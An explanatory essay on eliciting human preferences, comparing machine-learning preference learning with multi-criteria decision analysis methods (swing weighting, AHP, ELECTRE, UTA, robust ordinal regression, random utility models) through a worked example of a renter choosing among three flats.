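# Eliciting human preferences: learning from behaviour and structured multi-criteria elicitation

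## Two ways to find out what someone wants

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person or group wants and expressing it in a form that a calculation can use. Search engines, online shops and chatbots rely on models of preferences, as do banks, hospitals and public agencies when they compare borrowers, treatments or building sites. Most of the methods come from two research traditions. Preference learning, a part of machine learning, fits a model to many observed choices, rankings, ratings or clicks. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which grew out of operations research, uses structured questions to learn the preferences of a known decision maker, meaning the person or identified group that the model should represent.

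Both traditions produce a rule that ranks options, but they differ on what must be true of a person before anyone can claim that the rule captures what she wants.

### Three flats

Suppose a renter has to choose among three flats. She has scored each from 0 to 100 on three things she cares about.

| Flat | Cheapness | Short commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 50 |
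| C | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The flats are her options. Each column is a criterion, a scale on which either more is always better or less is always better. The operations researcher Bernard Roy set three conditions for a family of criteria: it should leave out nothing that matters, a better score should never count against an option, and no criterion should be redundant. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) repeat these conditions in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, a two-part survey of both fields.

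One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If A dominated B, the renter could cross B off. But A is cheaper than B and has a worse commute. A beats C on price and size but loses on commute, while B beats C on commute and size but loses on price. No flat dominates any other, so all three stay on the list. This is usual, and it gets worse in larger problems. Tsoukiàs points out in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology* that the set of undominated options can be so large that it is useless in practice.

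To get further, the renter needs a value function, a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. The simplest one multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.6 on cheapness and 0.2 on each of the others, A gets 64, C 56 and B 52. Swapping the weights on cheapness and commute gives B 72, C 56 and A 44. The ranking changes because the weights determine how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another, and the table doesn't contain that information.

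There are two obvious ways to get it. One is to fit a model to the choices of many renters, or to many of this renter's past choices. The other is to ask her.

Asking can take two forms. In direct elicitation, the renter supplies the weights, for example by saying how many points of cheapness she would give up for ten more points on commute. Hüllermeier and Słowiński consider this hard for most people, partly because the answer has to hold along the whole scale, at 20 points as much as at 90. In indirect elicitation, she gives holistic judgements, such as "B over A", without mentioning criteria, and the analyst who runs the session infers the weights. A and B tie on size, so if her value function is a weighted sum, "B over A" implies that 60 times her commute weight exceeds 40 times her cheapness weight, which narrows the possible weights but doesn't determine them.

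Preferences can also be classed as revealed or stated. An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone did, such as signing a lease, while a stated preference is what the person reports, such as in an interview. Both traditions use both kinds of evidence. Machine learning researchers train models on clicks and on star ratings, and an MCDA analyst may also start from decisions the client made years ago.

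### Where the traditions come from

In 1772 Benjamin Franklin described a way to do structured elicitation on paper. In a letter reprinted in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis* (Greco, Ehrgott and Figueira, 2016), he told a friend to write the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, estimate their weights, and strike out groups that balance, such as one reason for and two against, until it was clear which side outweighed the other. The modern field began with operational research, which Tsoukiàs dates to British military studies of radar and codebreaking in 1936–37. Its early practitioners usually looked for the option that maximised a single objective, but from the 1950s some objected that real decisions seldom have only one. *Short MCDM History*, by Steuer and Zionts, lists the landmarks: goal programming in 1955; Roy's ELECTRE methods and Ron Howard's term "decision analysis"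 in the mid-1960s; a conference in Columbia, South Carolina, in 1972; and the 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa that established value and utility theory for several criteria as a discipline.

Preference learning has older roots in psychology and economics. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone treated a comparison between two things as a noisy reading of their underlying values, which let him recover a scale from judgements that contradicted one another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy, without measuring their satisfaction. Daniel McFadden combined the two ideas in the 1970s, in statistical models of choices such as how people travel to work. Hüllermeier and Słowiński credit Gerald Tesauro with the first formal version in machine learning, in 1989. He trained a neural network on pairs of states, labelled with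 which was preferable, and the network could then score single states. In 2002 Thorsten Joachims did something similar for search engines, assuming that a user who clicks on one result and skips its neighbours prefers the one she clicked. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues started the line of work that became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used in training ChatGPT.

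### Five differences

Hüllermeier works in machine learning and Słowiński in decision analysis, and they compare their fields on thirteen points. Five of these concern what each field must assume.

The target comes first. A machine learning system looks for the predictor *h* with the lowest expected loss,

R(h) = E[ℓ(Y, h(X))],

where X describes the case, Y is the actual outcome (here, a choice), and ℓ is the penalty for predicting it wrongly. The expectation runs over a whole population. Since nobody knows the population's true distribution, the system minimises the average penalty over the examples it has. Predictions can still differ from person to person, but the quantity to minimise is an average, and a model that is right about nine renters in ten may be wrong about the tenth every time. MCDA has no population in view. The analyst works for one decision maker, or for a group whose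 members she can name, and a recommendation that fails that client has simply failed.

The two sides therefore describe people differently. In preference learning, a person is a list of features, perhaps age, location and browsing history, and the model learns how choices vary with them. In MCDA, the person appears only through the criteria. Hüllermeier and Słowiński give the example of choosing a holiday: parents with young children and a couple without any may look at the same brochures, but an analyst would build a different set of criteria for each. Our renter's table has a column for size because size matters to her. If she had owned a dog, it might also have had one for parks. So an MCDA analyst has already learned a good deal about the client before asking for any weights, and an error at this stage, such as a forgotten criterion, can persist through all the later steps.

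Preference learning usually has a lot of data. Researchers expect noise, so they treat the data as draws from a random process that no model will fit perfectly. MCDA data are scarce because decision makers get tired of answering, but the analyst can go back and ask. If the renter ranks a flat below one that it dominates, the analyst can show her the conflict and let her correct it, which isn't possible with a click recorded last year.

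Because MCDA works with little data, it needs stronger assumptions about the form of preferences, which it usually states as axioms. Preference learning can often use weaker assumptions because it has more data. A neural network can learn preferences of almost any form from enough examples, although machine learning also uses simple linear models. The example of the flats shows the drawback a strong assumption can have.

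If the renter says she prefers B to A, a weighted sum that fits her answer also ranks B above C, because B's lead over C is half its lead over A, plus ten times the weight on size. No set of weights can put C alone at the top, since C lies exactly halfway between A and B on the first two criteria and below both on the third. But points above 60 on any criterion might make almost no difference to her. If we count those points as zero and weight the criteria equally, A is worth 60 + 30 + 50 = 140, B is worth 150 and C is worth 160. In that case, the weighted sum correctly reproduces her preference for B over A but recommends B, when she would be happiest in C.

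A more flexible model could represent her ceiling at 60, but it would need to observe many of her choices to find it. An analyst who thought to ask could find it with a single question about whether a rise from 60 to 80 on commute would be worth anything to her.

The last of the five differences is how each field judges success. In preference learning, researchers hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and count how often it predicts the held-back choices. In MCDA, the process ends when the decision maker accepts the recommendation or decides to change the problem. Analysts also check robustness, meaning whether the recommendation stays the same when the weights change slightly. Hüllermeier and Słowiński concede that satisfaction is hard to measure. They argue that comparing the two fields experimentally would be meaningless, because the fields have no common context of use,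 there is no objective truth to reach, and nobody can measure how much the decision maker has learned.

That argument seems right about comparisons of predictive accuracy, since many MCDA analysts are not trying to predict anything. But it does not rule out other comparisons, such as asking which renters still stand by their choice a year later.

The two fields overlap more than the five contrasts suggest. A large branch of MCDA, called preference disaggregation, fits value functions to examples of a decision maker's judgements, and *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) describes it as sharing a philosophy with machine learning. Some of this work also evaluates methods by their accuracy, as machine learning does. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, studied UTADIS, a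 method that infers an additive value function and cut-off points from options already sorted into ordered categories. With 20 examples from the QS university rankings, penalising squared errors instead of absolute ones raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average. But across their tests, when a tenth of the examples were misplaced by two or more categories, squaring could lower accuracy by up to 9.2 points.

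But the QS categories follow a rule of the same general form as the one the method fits, so there is a right answer to recover. It is less clear that the renter's preferences have a right answer in this sense.

### Discovered or formed?

The two traditions disagree most deeply about whether a preference exists before it is modelled. Preference learning, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe it, presumes a "ground truth", a process that generated the data and existed before the model. On this view, the renter either prefers B to A or does not, and the task is to find out which.

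MCDA has two schools, and neither quite shares this view. The normative school, identified with classical decision analysis, works out what an ideally rational decision maker ought to choose. The "aiding" school, which owes most to Roy, holds that preferences about the options at hand do not exist in advance. The decision maker forms them while answering questions, seeing what her answers imply, and revising. Roy distinguished three approaches in *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993): a realist describes to discover, an axiomatic theorist looks for norms to prescribe, and a constructivist adopts working hypotheses to recommend.

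Each position has an obvious weakness. The normative school has to explain why its axioms should bind people who break them. Tsoukiàs recalls that the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that people systematically violate the axioms of expected utility, even in very simple choices. A defender can reply that the axioms set a standard for choices rather than describe them, and that people's mistakes in addition don't invalidate arithmetic either. That reply is fair if the renter wants to obey the axiom once she sees the conflict, but if the conflict doesn't bother her, the analyst's model doesn't represent her preferences.

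Preference learning has a problem when a prediction is used as advice. Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that neither tomorrow's weather nor a patient's disease depends on what is predicted, whereas a therapy is a decision, and there may be no true answer for a model to learn from. A model's prediction of which flat the renter will sign for can be checked against the lease she signs, but records of leases show which flat she should take only if we assume that people generally sign for what they want.

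The aiding school avoids both problems but has to explain how helping the renter form a preference differs from talking her into one, if she had none beforehand. Its answer is transparency, since she can see how each of her answers changes the recommendation and can take answers back. The process should also bring the decision into line with her objectives and values, which means that these must already exist, at least in outline. The constructive view is therefore most plausible in a moderate form, where the renter arrives knowing that she likes short commutes and works out only in the interview how much rent ten minutes are worth to her. Roy (2010), in *Two conceptions of decision aiding*, himself allowed that a mainly positivist and a mainly constructivist conception are compatible.

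The choice between these views matters in practice when someone changes her mind. Suppose the renter picks A on Monday and B on Thursday, and nothing about the flats has changed. Someone fitting a model to her choices will treat at least part of the difference as noise and average over it. A normative analyst will look for the axiom she has broken and ask her to repair the inconsistency. An analyst of the aiding school may take Thursday's answer as the better one, because the renter had thought about it by then.

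## How structured multi-criteria methods build a preference model

Analysts of both schools follow much the same steps with a decision maker. They agree with her on the options and criteria, question her, combine her answers into a model, show her what it recommends, and return to earlier steps wherever she objects. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual, divides the work into eight steps and says teams should expect to revisit earlier ones. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a shorter loop of collecting preference information, building a model that can compare options when neither dominates the other, and deriving a recommendation. The main methods differ in the questions the analyst asks and in what a weight means.

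### Settling the criteria

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, suggests opening by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one in the decision at hand. People tend to suggest criteria quickly, but it takes longer to check them against Roy's conditions that criteria should be exhaustive, monotonic and non-redundant.

Exhaustiveness is hard to check because people are often unsure of their own objectives. In the manual's running example, a family needs a toaster. Fred Jones buys one on his way home from work, thinking only about toasting evenly and avoiding burnt fingers. He returns it when his wife mentions that a friend's toaster has a warming rack, a feature that had not occurred to him.

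A criterion is not monotonic if more of it is sometimes better and sometimes worse. For example, a renter who dislikes cleaning may want a flat of about 60 square metres and no larger. Closeness to 60 square metres then works as a criterion, but floor area itself doesn't.

The manual describes a test for redundancy that compares two drugs a company might develop. They cost the same, should earn the same and are otherwise alike, but one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, medical need matters to it apart from revenue, and both criteria can stay. Our renter could apply the test to commuting time and distance from the office. If she wouldn't care which of two flats was nearer when both journeys took the same time, listing both criteria would count her commute twice.

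Most lists have six to twenty criteria, according to the manual, though choosing where to put nuclear waste may need more than a hundred.

### Additive value functions

The most common model adds up an option's scores after weighting them:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a).

Here *a* is an option, v₁(a) is its score on the first criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and w₁ is the weight of that criterion. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book is the standard treatment of the model.

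The scores have to express value, which need not be proportional to a measured quantity such as price. Morton shows how to use bisection to find the curve that relates the two. Suppose a buyer is looking at houses that cost between £120,000 and £220,000. The analyst asks her which price divides that range into two price cuts she would value equally. If she answers £180,000, a cut from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth as much to her as a further cut to £120,000, so £180,000 scores 50. The analyst can then split each half in the same way.

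Bisection would also reveal the renter's ceiling at 60 points, and an additive model with that curve could recommend flat C.

All this assumes that the decision maker has strengths of preference as well as preferences. Morton's example is a thirsty person who slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefers either to no drink. An observer can see which drink she picks but, as Morton concedes, not how much more she likes it. He still thinks the idea is natural enough to rely on. The scores therefore rest on the decision maker's own report, and the main check on them is whether her answers are consistent. For example, if moving from the outermost zone of a city to the middle one would make her two-thirds as happy as moving all the way to the centre, the first move should feel twice as good to her as moving from the middle zone to the centre.

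Some people resist putting numbers on their preferences. With the MACBETH software, they can describe the difference in appeal between two options in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and the program looks for scores that fit these descriptions.

Adding up the scores is valid only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that her preferences among options that differ on some criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. To check this, the manual suggests asking whether she can score the options on one criterion without looking at their scores on the rest. Diners can usually choose a main course without seeing the wine list, but many can't choose a wine without knowing the main course. Morton gives the example of a house whose extra rooms are worth more to him at a low price, because he can then afford to fill them with party guests, than at a high price, when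 they only add to the cleaning. A fixed number of points for space therefore can't fit both cases.

With just two criteria, additivity requires something stricter, which Morton calls the Reidemeister condition. Suppose that the following three exchanges would each leave the renter exactly as well off as before:

- cheapness falls from 50 to 40 and commute rises from 30 to 40;
- cheapness falls from 90 to 75 and commute rises from 30 to 40;
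- cheapness falls from 50 to 40 and commute rises from 60 to 80.

If her value function is additive, both falls in cheapness and both rises in commute must be worth the same amount to her. She must then also be indifferent to a fall in cheapness from 90 to 75 combined with a rise in commute from 60 to 80. Conversely, under some technical assumptions, if her preferences always pass this test, an additive function represents them. An analyst can therefore test whether a person's preferences are additive by asking about such trade-offs, and may find that they are not.

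When independence fails, the analyst can often restructure the criteria. A buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but doesn't need both, probably cares about having somewhere to exercise, so that single criterion can replace the two. Setting minimum levels can also help by removing options so bad on one criterion that nothing makes up for it. If these changes don't work, the model needs a form other than a weighted sum. Health economists, for example, multiply years of life by a factor for their quality, because a weighted sum would give a positive score to excellent health lasting zero years.

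### Swing weighting

Once the scales are fixed, the analyst needs weights. Morton regards it as meaningless to ask how important price is compared with size, because the question doesn't specify how much price and how much size, although people readily answer it. Similarly, people can decide how much to pay for a safety feature that would save a certain number of lives, but nobody can say whether money or lives matter more in general.

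In swing weighting, the analyst asks about specific improvements. Morton has the buyer imagine a house that scores at the bottom of every scale, and a fairy godmother who will raise one criterion at a time to the top. The buyer says which criterion she would raise first, then how much each of the other improvements is worth compared with that one.

Suppose our renter considers a flat that scores 0 on everything. She would value raising cheapness to 100 as much as raising commute to 100, so each gets 100 swing points. She would value the same rise in size half as much, so size gets 50. Dividing each by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Flat A then scores 54, B scores 62 and C scores 56.

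These weights apply only to the scales they were set for. Suppose the analyst redraws each scale, as is common, so that 0 is the worst of the three flats and 100 is the best. The full swing in cheapness used to cover 100 old points and now covers only 40, from B to A. The swing in commute covers 60 old points and the swing in size covers 10. Multiplied by the old weights, the new swings are worth 16, 24 and 2, so the new weights are about 0.38, 0.57 and 0.05.

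| Flat | Original scales and weights | New scales, old weights | New scales, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 60 | 43 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 62 |
| C | 56 | 40 | 48 |

With the correct weights, the order is still B, C, A. Keeping the old weights would put A and B in a tie and C far behind, although neither the flats nor the renter's preferences have changed. The mistake is easy to make because a weight depends on the scale as well as on her preferences, but "size counts for 20%" sounds like a fact about her alone.

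It also explains why a criterion that everyone thinks vital can deserve a low weight. In the manual's example, a shopper has a shortlist of five cars. If their prices differ by only £200, price should have little influence on her choice, however careful she is with money. If they differ by £2,000, price may deserve much more influence. When the Joneses weight their criteria for choosing a toaster, Fred wants evenness of toasting to come first. His daughter points out that every toaster on the list toasts evenly, so they give evenness half the weight of price.

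Morton also describes a way to derive weights without asking how many times better one swing is than another. Suppose a buyer prefers a cramped house at £120,000 to a roomy one at £220,000. The analyst raises the price of the cramped house until the buyer no longer prefers it. If that happens at £180,000, and the £60,000 rise is worth 50 points on her value curve for cost, then those 50 points offset the whole swing in size, so size gets half the weight of cost. Questions that are equivalent in the model can feel different to the person answering them, so Morton recommends asking in more than one way.

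The next step is sensitivity analysis, the usual check on robustness. If the renter's weight on size stays at 0.2, B remains first until the weight on cheapness rises from 0.4 to 0.48, when A ties with it. At that point, she values the commute swing at two-thirds of the cheapness swing. If she is sure that she values it more than that, she doesn't need to settle the exact figure.

The Joneses use the same technique when their model produces a surprising winner, a Tefal that the consumer magazine *Which?* had left out of its best buys. Fred suspects that even toasting still has too little weight, so his daughter doubles it. The toaster he first bought then scores higher, but so does the Tefal, which toasts just as evenly. The family decides that the original weights were closer to what it values.

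### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from ratios. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, illustrates it with a family choosing among three houses on eight criteria. For every pair of criteria, the family states which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 for equal importance to 9 for the greatest difference. If our renter considered cheapness and commute equally important, and each twice as important as size, her matrix would look like this:

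| | Cheapness | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Commute | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each entry is the importance of the row's criterion divided by the importance of the column's. Because these answers are perfectly consistent, dividing any column by its sum gives the weights, as Saaty notes in *How to Make a Decision*. Here the weights are again 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

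Real answers seldom agree so well. Suppose she calls commute four times as important as size and leaves her other answers alone. Cheapness is now equal to commute but only twice as important as size, and the columns give different weights. Saaty's solution is the principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights *w* for which

Mw = λw,

where M is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. If we weight the columns by *w* and add across each row, we get *w* back, multiplied by a constant. In this case the weights are about 0.38 for cheapness, 0.47 for commute and 0.15 for size, a compromise among her three answers. Saaty also calculates a consistency ratio, which shows whether the answers conflict too much to use.

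The family in his example then compares the houses in pairs on each criterion, and the same calculation turns these comparisons into scores that add up to 1. Multiplying each house's scores by the criteria weights and adding the results gives 0.369 for house B, 0.345 for house A and 0.285 for house C.

Saaty reports an optics experiment as evidence that people can make ratio judgements. He placed four identical chairs between 9 and 28 yards from a light and asked his children, aged five and seven, to compare their brightness in pairs. The resulting weights were close to what the inverse square law predicts. This suggests that ratio judgements can recover a quantity that exists. But brightness doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the experiment can't show that a ratio between how much "size" and "commute" matter to someone choosing a home exists in the same way.

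Another problem is that the family compares the importance of two criteria without any mention of the ranges over which the houses differ. Morton's objection to questions about importance therefore applies to AHP, and the omission affects the ranking.

### Rank reversal

Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal the best known and most cited drawback of AHP. Belton and Gear demonstrated it in 1983, and it can be reproduced with the flats. If the scores in the renter's table are read as her ratio judgements, A is twice as cheap as B. In what Saaty calls its distributive mode, AHP divides each column by its total. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B then gets 0.360, C 0.324 and A 0.316.

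Now a second flat, identical to B, comes up in B's building. The renter has no new information about A or C, but when the analyst recalculates, each copy of B gets 0.259, A gets 0.243 and C gets 0.240, so A has moved ahead of C. With four extra copies of B on the market, A would also overtake B.

The totals cause this. The second B raises the commute total from 180 to 270 points, so each commute point contributes a third less to a flat's score. The cheapness total rises only from 180 to 220, so each cheapness point loses less than a fifth of its effect. C's only advantage over A is its commute, which now counts for less, although nobody asked the renter whether it should.

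Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded that AHP's rankings are arbitrary. He traced the problem to the assumption that an analyst can set the weights on the upper levels of a hierarchy, such as the criteria, without regard to the levels below. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) gives a similar diagnosis and proposes linking the weights to the way the analyst normalises the scores. In the flats example, the original order returns if each weight grows in proportion to its column's total when the analyst adds the second B. Swing weights needed the same correction when the scales changed.

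The first part of Saaty's reply is a technical alternative, the ideal mode. The analyst divides each score by the best score on that criterion and compares new options only with that best score, so adding a copy of B changes nothing. But the two modes can disagree even before the copy is added. With the renter's scores and weights, the ideal mode ranks A ahead of C.

The other part is that ranks sometimes ought to change. Saaty, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, argues that new options can alter the weights of existing criteria, as when something stops being scarce, and that a theory which scores options one at a time has trouble representing this. He is right about some choices, since a collector may care less for a stamp once a box of identical ones turns up. But the renter wants somewhere to live, and a second B gives her no reason to think worse of C's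 commute. If rarity did matter to her, the analyst could ask about it and make it a criterion. In the distributive mode, rarity affects the ranking whether or not she cares about it, so Dyer's objection seems to me the stronger one for a method meant to represent her preferences.

### Outranking

Additive models and AHP both let a large enough gain on one criterion make up for any loss on another, but Roy's ELECTRE methods don't. The analyst takes two options at a time and tests the statement "*a* is at least as good as *b*". If the statement passes, *a* outranks *b*. Hüllermeier and Słowiński set out two tests for this statement.

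The concordance test works like a weighted vote on the statement that *a* is at least as good as *b*. Each criterion that supports the statement contributes its weight, and the total must reach λ, a threshold between half the total weight and all of it. The weights are voting power rather than rates of exchange, because they don't multiply the scores. Two further thresholds allow for imprecise scores. A criterion contributes its full weight if *a* trails *b* on it by no more than the indifference threshold, and nothing if *a* trails by the preference threshold or more. Between the two thresholds, its contribution falls steadily.

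The discordance test gives every criterion a veto. If *b* beats *a* on any criterion by at least the veto threshold, *a* doesn't outrank *b*, regardless of the vote.

In the renter's example, cheapness and commute each have a voting weight of 0.4, and size has 0.2. The indifference threshold is 5 points, the preference threshold is 15, the veto threshold is 40, and λ is 0.6. A outranks C because cheapness and size support A with a combined weight of 0.6, which meets λ, and C's 30-point lead on commute is too small for a veto. C doesn't outrank A, because it gets 0.4 for commute and half of the 0.2 for size, where it trails by 10 points, and the total of 0.5 is below λ. B outranks C in the same way.

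Between A and B, each statement gets 0.6 of the vote, since each flat wins one heavily weighted criterion and they tie on size. But B leads by 60 on commute and A leads by 40 on cheapness, so both statements are vetoed. Neither flat outranks the other, so they are incomparable.

Incomparability differs from indifference. An indifferent renter could toss a coin, but A and B differ so sharply that the analyst cannot rank them without learning more. According to the manual, missing information can also make options incomparable, and outranking lets the analysis continue without forcing anyone to judge them equal. In this example, the renter would rule out C and still have A and B to consider.

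Swing weighting ranked C second, ahead of A, because C's 30-point lead on commute outweighed A's smaller leads on other criteria. In ELECTRE that lead counts as one vote, the same as a lead of 15 would. Swing weighting suits the renter better if she thinks a much better commute can make up for a higher rent; otherwise ELECTRE does.

According to the manual, the main concern about outranking is that its definitions and thresholds are rather arbitrary. The flats example shows this. If the veto threshold is raised from 40 to 50, B outranks A. Without a veto, the two flats outrank each other, which counts as indifference. The method does reflect political reality, according to the manual, because an option that is terrible on one criterion can provoke strong opposition whatever its average. A veto threshold is easiest to defend where it marks a limit the decision maker already recognises, such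 as a rent she can't pay.

### Working backwards from comparisons

Direct questions about weights and thresholds are hard to answer. By 1967 Peter Fishburn had listed 24 methods for estimating additive utilities, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński take as a sign of how difficult the task is. They also cite psychologists who found that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them. Indirect methods therefore start from people's decisions.

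In UTA, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982, the decision maker compares a few reference options that she knows well. The analyst marks several breakpoints on each criterion's scale and treats the value at each breakpoint as an unknown, with straight lines in between. The values may never fall as the scores rise. The lowest level of each criterion is worth 0, and the highest levels together are worth 1. Every comparison then becomes a constraint: if she prefers *a* to *b*, then

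U(a) ≥ U(b) + ε,

where U is the overall value and ε is a small positive margin. All these conditions are linear, so a computer can use linear programming to find values that reproduce her comparisons as closely as possible. The result is a complete value function, and she never had to state a weight. With forty flats on the market, she could compare the six she has visited and let the model rank the rest.

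The weakness of UTA is that many value functions usually fit the same comparisons equally well but may rank the other options differently. The program returns only one of them, so part of the recommendation may depend on which function it returns rather than on anything she said.

In 2008, Salvatore Greco and colleagues presented robust ordinal regression, a method that keeps every value function compatible with the decision-maker's answers. One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it is at least as good under all of these functions, and *possibly* preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. To test whether a preference is necessary, the computer searches for a compatible function that ranks the pair the other way. If none exists, the preference is necessary.

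The flats example can be worked out by hand. If the renter's value function is a weighted sum with no negative weights, B's lead over C is half its lead over A plus ten times the weight on size. The renter has said only that she prefers B to A, but that makes the first term positive, and the second can't be negative. B is therefore necessarily preferred to C, although she never compared them.

The order of A and C depends on the weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, C leads A by 56 to 54, but with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A leads C by 53 to 52. Both sets of weights put B above A, so A and C are each possibly preferred to the other. The analyst can therefore ask the renter to compare A and C next. If she says that she prefers C, the ranking is B, C, A under every remaining set of weights, so two answers are enough to determine the ranking even though the weights are still unknown.

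If she doesn't want to answer another question, the analyst can sample compatible value functions at random and count how often each flat scores highest. If every compatible set of weights is equally likely, C scores higher than A in exactly three-quarters of them. The equal likelihood is the analyst's assumption, so this doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that she prefers C. Robust ordinal regression itself gives no basis for treating one compatible function as more credible than another.

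Whether a preference counts as "necessary" depends on which functions the analyst allows. In its general form, robust ordinal regression allows any additive function whose values never fall as scores rise, including one that levels off at 60 and puts C first. Her single answer would then not settle whether she prefers B or C, and the analyst would have to ask her.

### What the decision maker has to supply

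All these methods require someone who can judge trade-offs, at least when comparing whole options. Swing weighting requires the most explicit judgements, because the decision maker must say how much better one improvement is than another. ELECTRE needs fewer judgements of that kind, but Hüllermeier and Słowiński consider its thresholds no easier to state directly. With UTA or robust ordinal regression, the decision maker only has to make statements such as "B over A", but the analyst has to supply more of the model's form. Some people refuse to make certain trade-offs, such as environmental harm against cost. Morton suggests removing the options they find unacceptable and, if that doesn't settle the decision, considering an outranking method.

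The decision-maker must also have time to make many judgements. In Saaty's example, a family choosing among three houses compares eight criteria in pairs, which takes 28 judgements, and then compares the houses in pairs on each criterion, which takes another 24, for a total of 52. Analysts can limit the effort required. Morton advises against pressing for a distinction between a score of 50 and one of 51, since small errors often leave the recommendation unchanged.

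Finally, she has to be willing to revise. According to the manual, analysts don't assume that people arrive with coherent preferences, and the process is supposed to help them form reasonably coherent ones. When the result clashes with her intuition, she and the analyst should look for the reason, which may be a missing criterion, a wrong weight or an intuition that she gives up on reflection. The analyst has to judge which it is. The model will fit her answers whether she dropped her objection because she understood something or because the chart looked authoritative.

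## How preferences are learned from choices and behaviour

Most preference learning starts from records of what people did, such as the lease a renter signed or the flats she opened on a listings site. Usually nobody can ask them why they did it. To infer preferences from these records, a researcher has to assume something about how preferences lead to actions, and the methods differ mainly in that assumption.

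### What a choice reveals

The oldest assumption is that people choose what they prefer. Samuelson's 1938 proposal rests on this, and its strict form leaves out motives. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the theory starts from choices and uses a preference ordering only as a formal way to represent them. "She prefers B to A" then just means that she takes B when both are available.

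The economist Amartya Sen criticised the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* recounts one of his arguments, that the word "reveal" presupposes an inner state, which a given action may or may not express. The renter may have signed for B because she wrongly believed that A was damp, or because she has always lived in that district and never looked elsewhere. She may also have promised a friend to live nearby, a kind of motive Sen called commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his view that a choice can be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

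*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. This counts against the view that motives don't matter as long as choices are consistent. Suppose two identical flats are free in B's building and the renter takes one of them over C. If a week later only one is left and a colleague needs it, she takes C. Her choices look inconsistent, since removing a duplicate shouldn't make C better than B, but they make sense if we know that she won't take the last one.

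Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, concludes that modern versions of the theory partly escape this criticism, but that it still applies outside consumer choice and markets. That boundary seems reasonable. A summary of past choices may be enough to predict how many people will rent in B's district next year, but choosing a flat for the renter requires knowing whether she would still want B after learning that A is dry.

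### A stable value plus noise

The renter may also pick A on Monday and B on Thursday, which looks like a contradiction if each choice reveals a fixed preference. Random utility models allow for it. On each occasion, option *a* has the utility

u(a) = v(a) + ε(a),

where v(a) is a stable value and ε(a) is random noise, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone's comparisons of 1927 fit this pattern. The psychologist Duncan Luce started from a different idea, the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. McFadden's work of the 1970s connects the two. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices obey Luce's axiom. With two options, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

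P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(B) − v(A)) / σ)).

Here σ is the scale of the noise. Swing weighting gave the renter's flats values of 54 for A, 62 for B and 56 for C. If σ is 10, B's 8-point lead over A divided by σ is 0.8, and she chooses B over A about 69% of the time. She chooses B over C 65% of the time and C over A 55% of the time. When all three are available, the chance that she chooses a flat with value v is proportional to exp(v/σ), so she chooses B half the time, C 27% and A 22%.

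Learning runs this calculation backwards. The likelihood of a set of comparisons is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to what people actually chose:

L(v) = ∏ P(chosen option over rejected option).

The researcher looks for the values that maximize L. Suppose the renter picks B over A in seven of ten choices. If p is the chance of choosing B, the likelihood is p⁷(1 − p)³, which peaks at p = 0.7. This corresponds to a gap of about 8.5 points. A gap of 8 fits almost as well, and even a gap of zero makes the data 44% as likely as the best fit does. Ten choices are too few to estimate the gap precisely, which is one reason preference learning needs so much data.

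If the values are weighted sums of the flats' features, Hüllermeier and Słowiński show that learning the weights becomes a classification problem. They turn each comparison into a row of differences between the two options, labelled with the one the person preferred. For B and A, the row is −40 on cheapness, +60 on commute and 0 on size. The zero means this comparison gives no information about the weight on size, so the learner needs other pairs. With enough of them, it learns the same kind of weights that an analyst asks for directly.

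The scale of these values is arbitrary, however. The probabilities stay the same if we add 50 to every flat's value, or if we double all the values and σ together. A researcher who sees only choices therefore can't tell whether a renter cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully.

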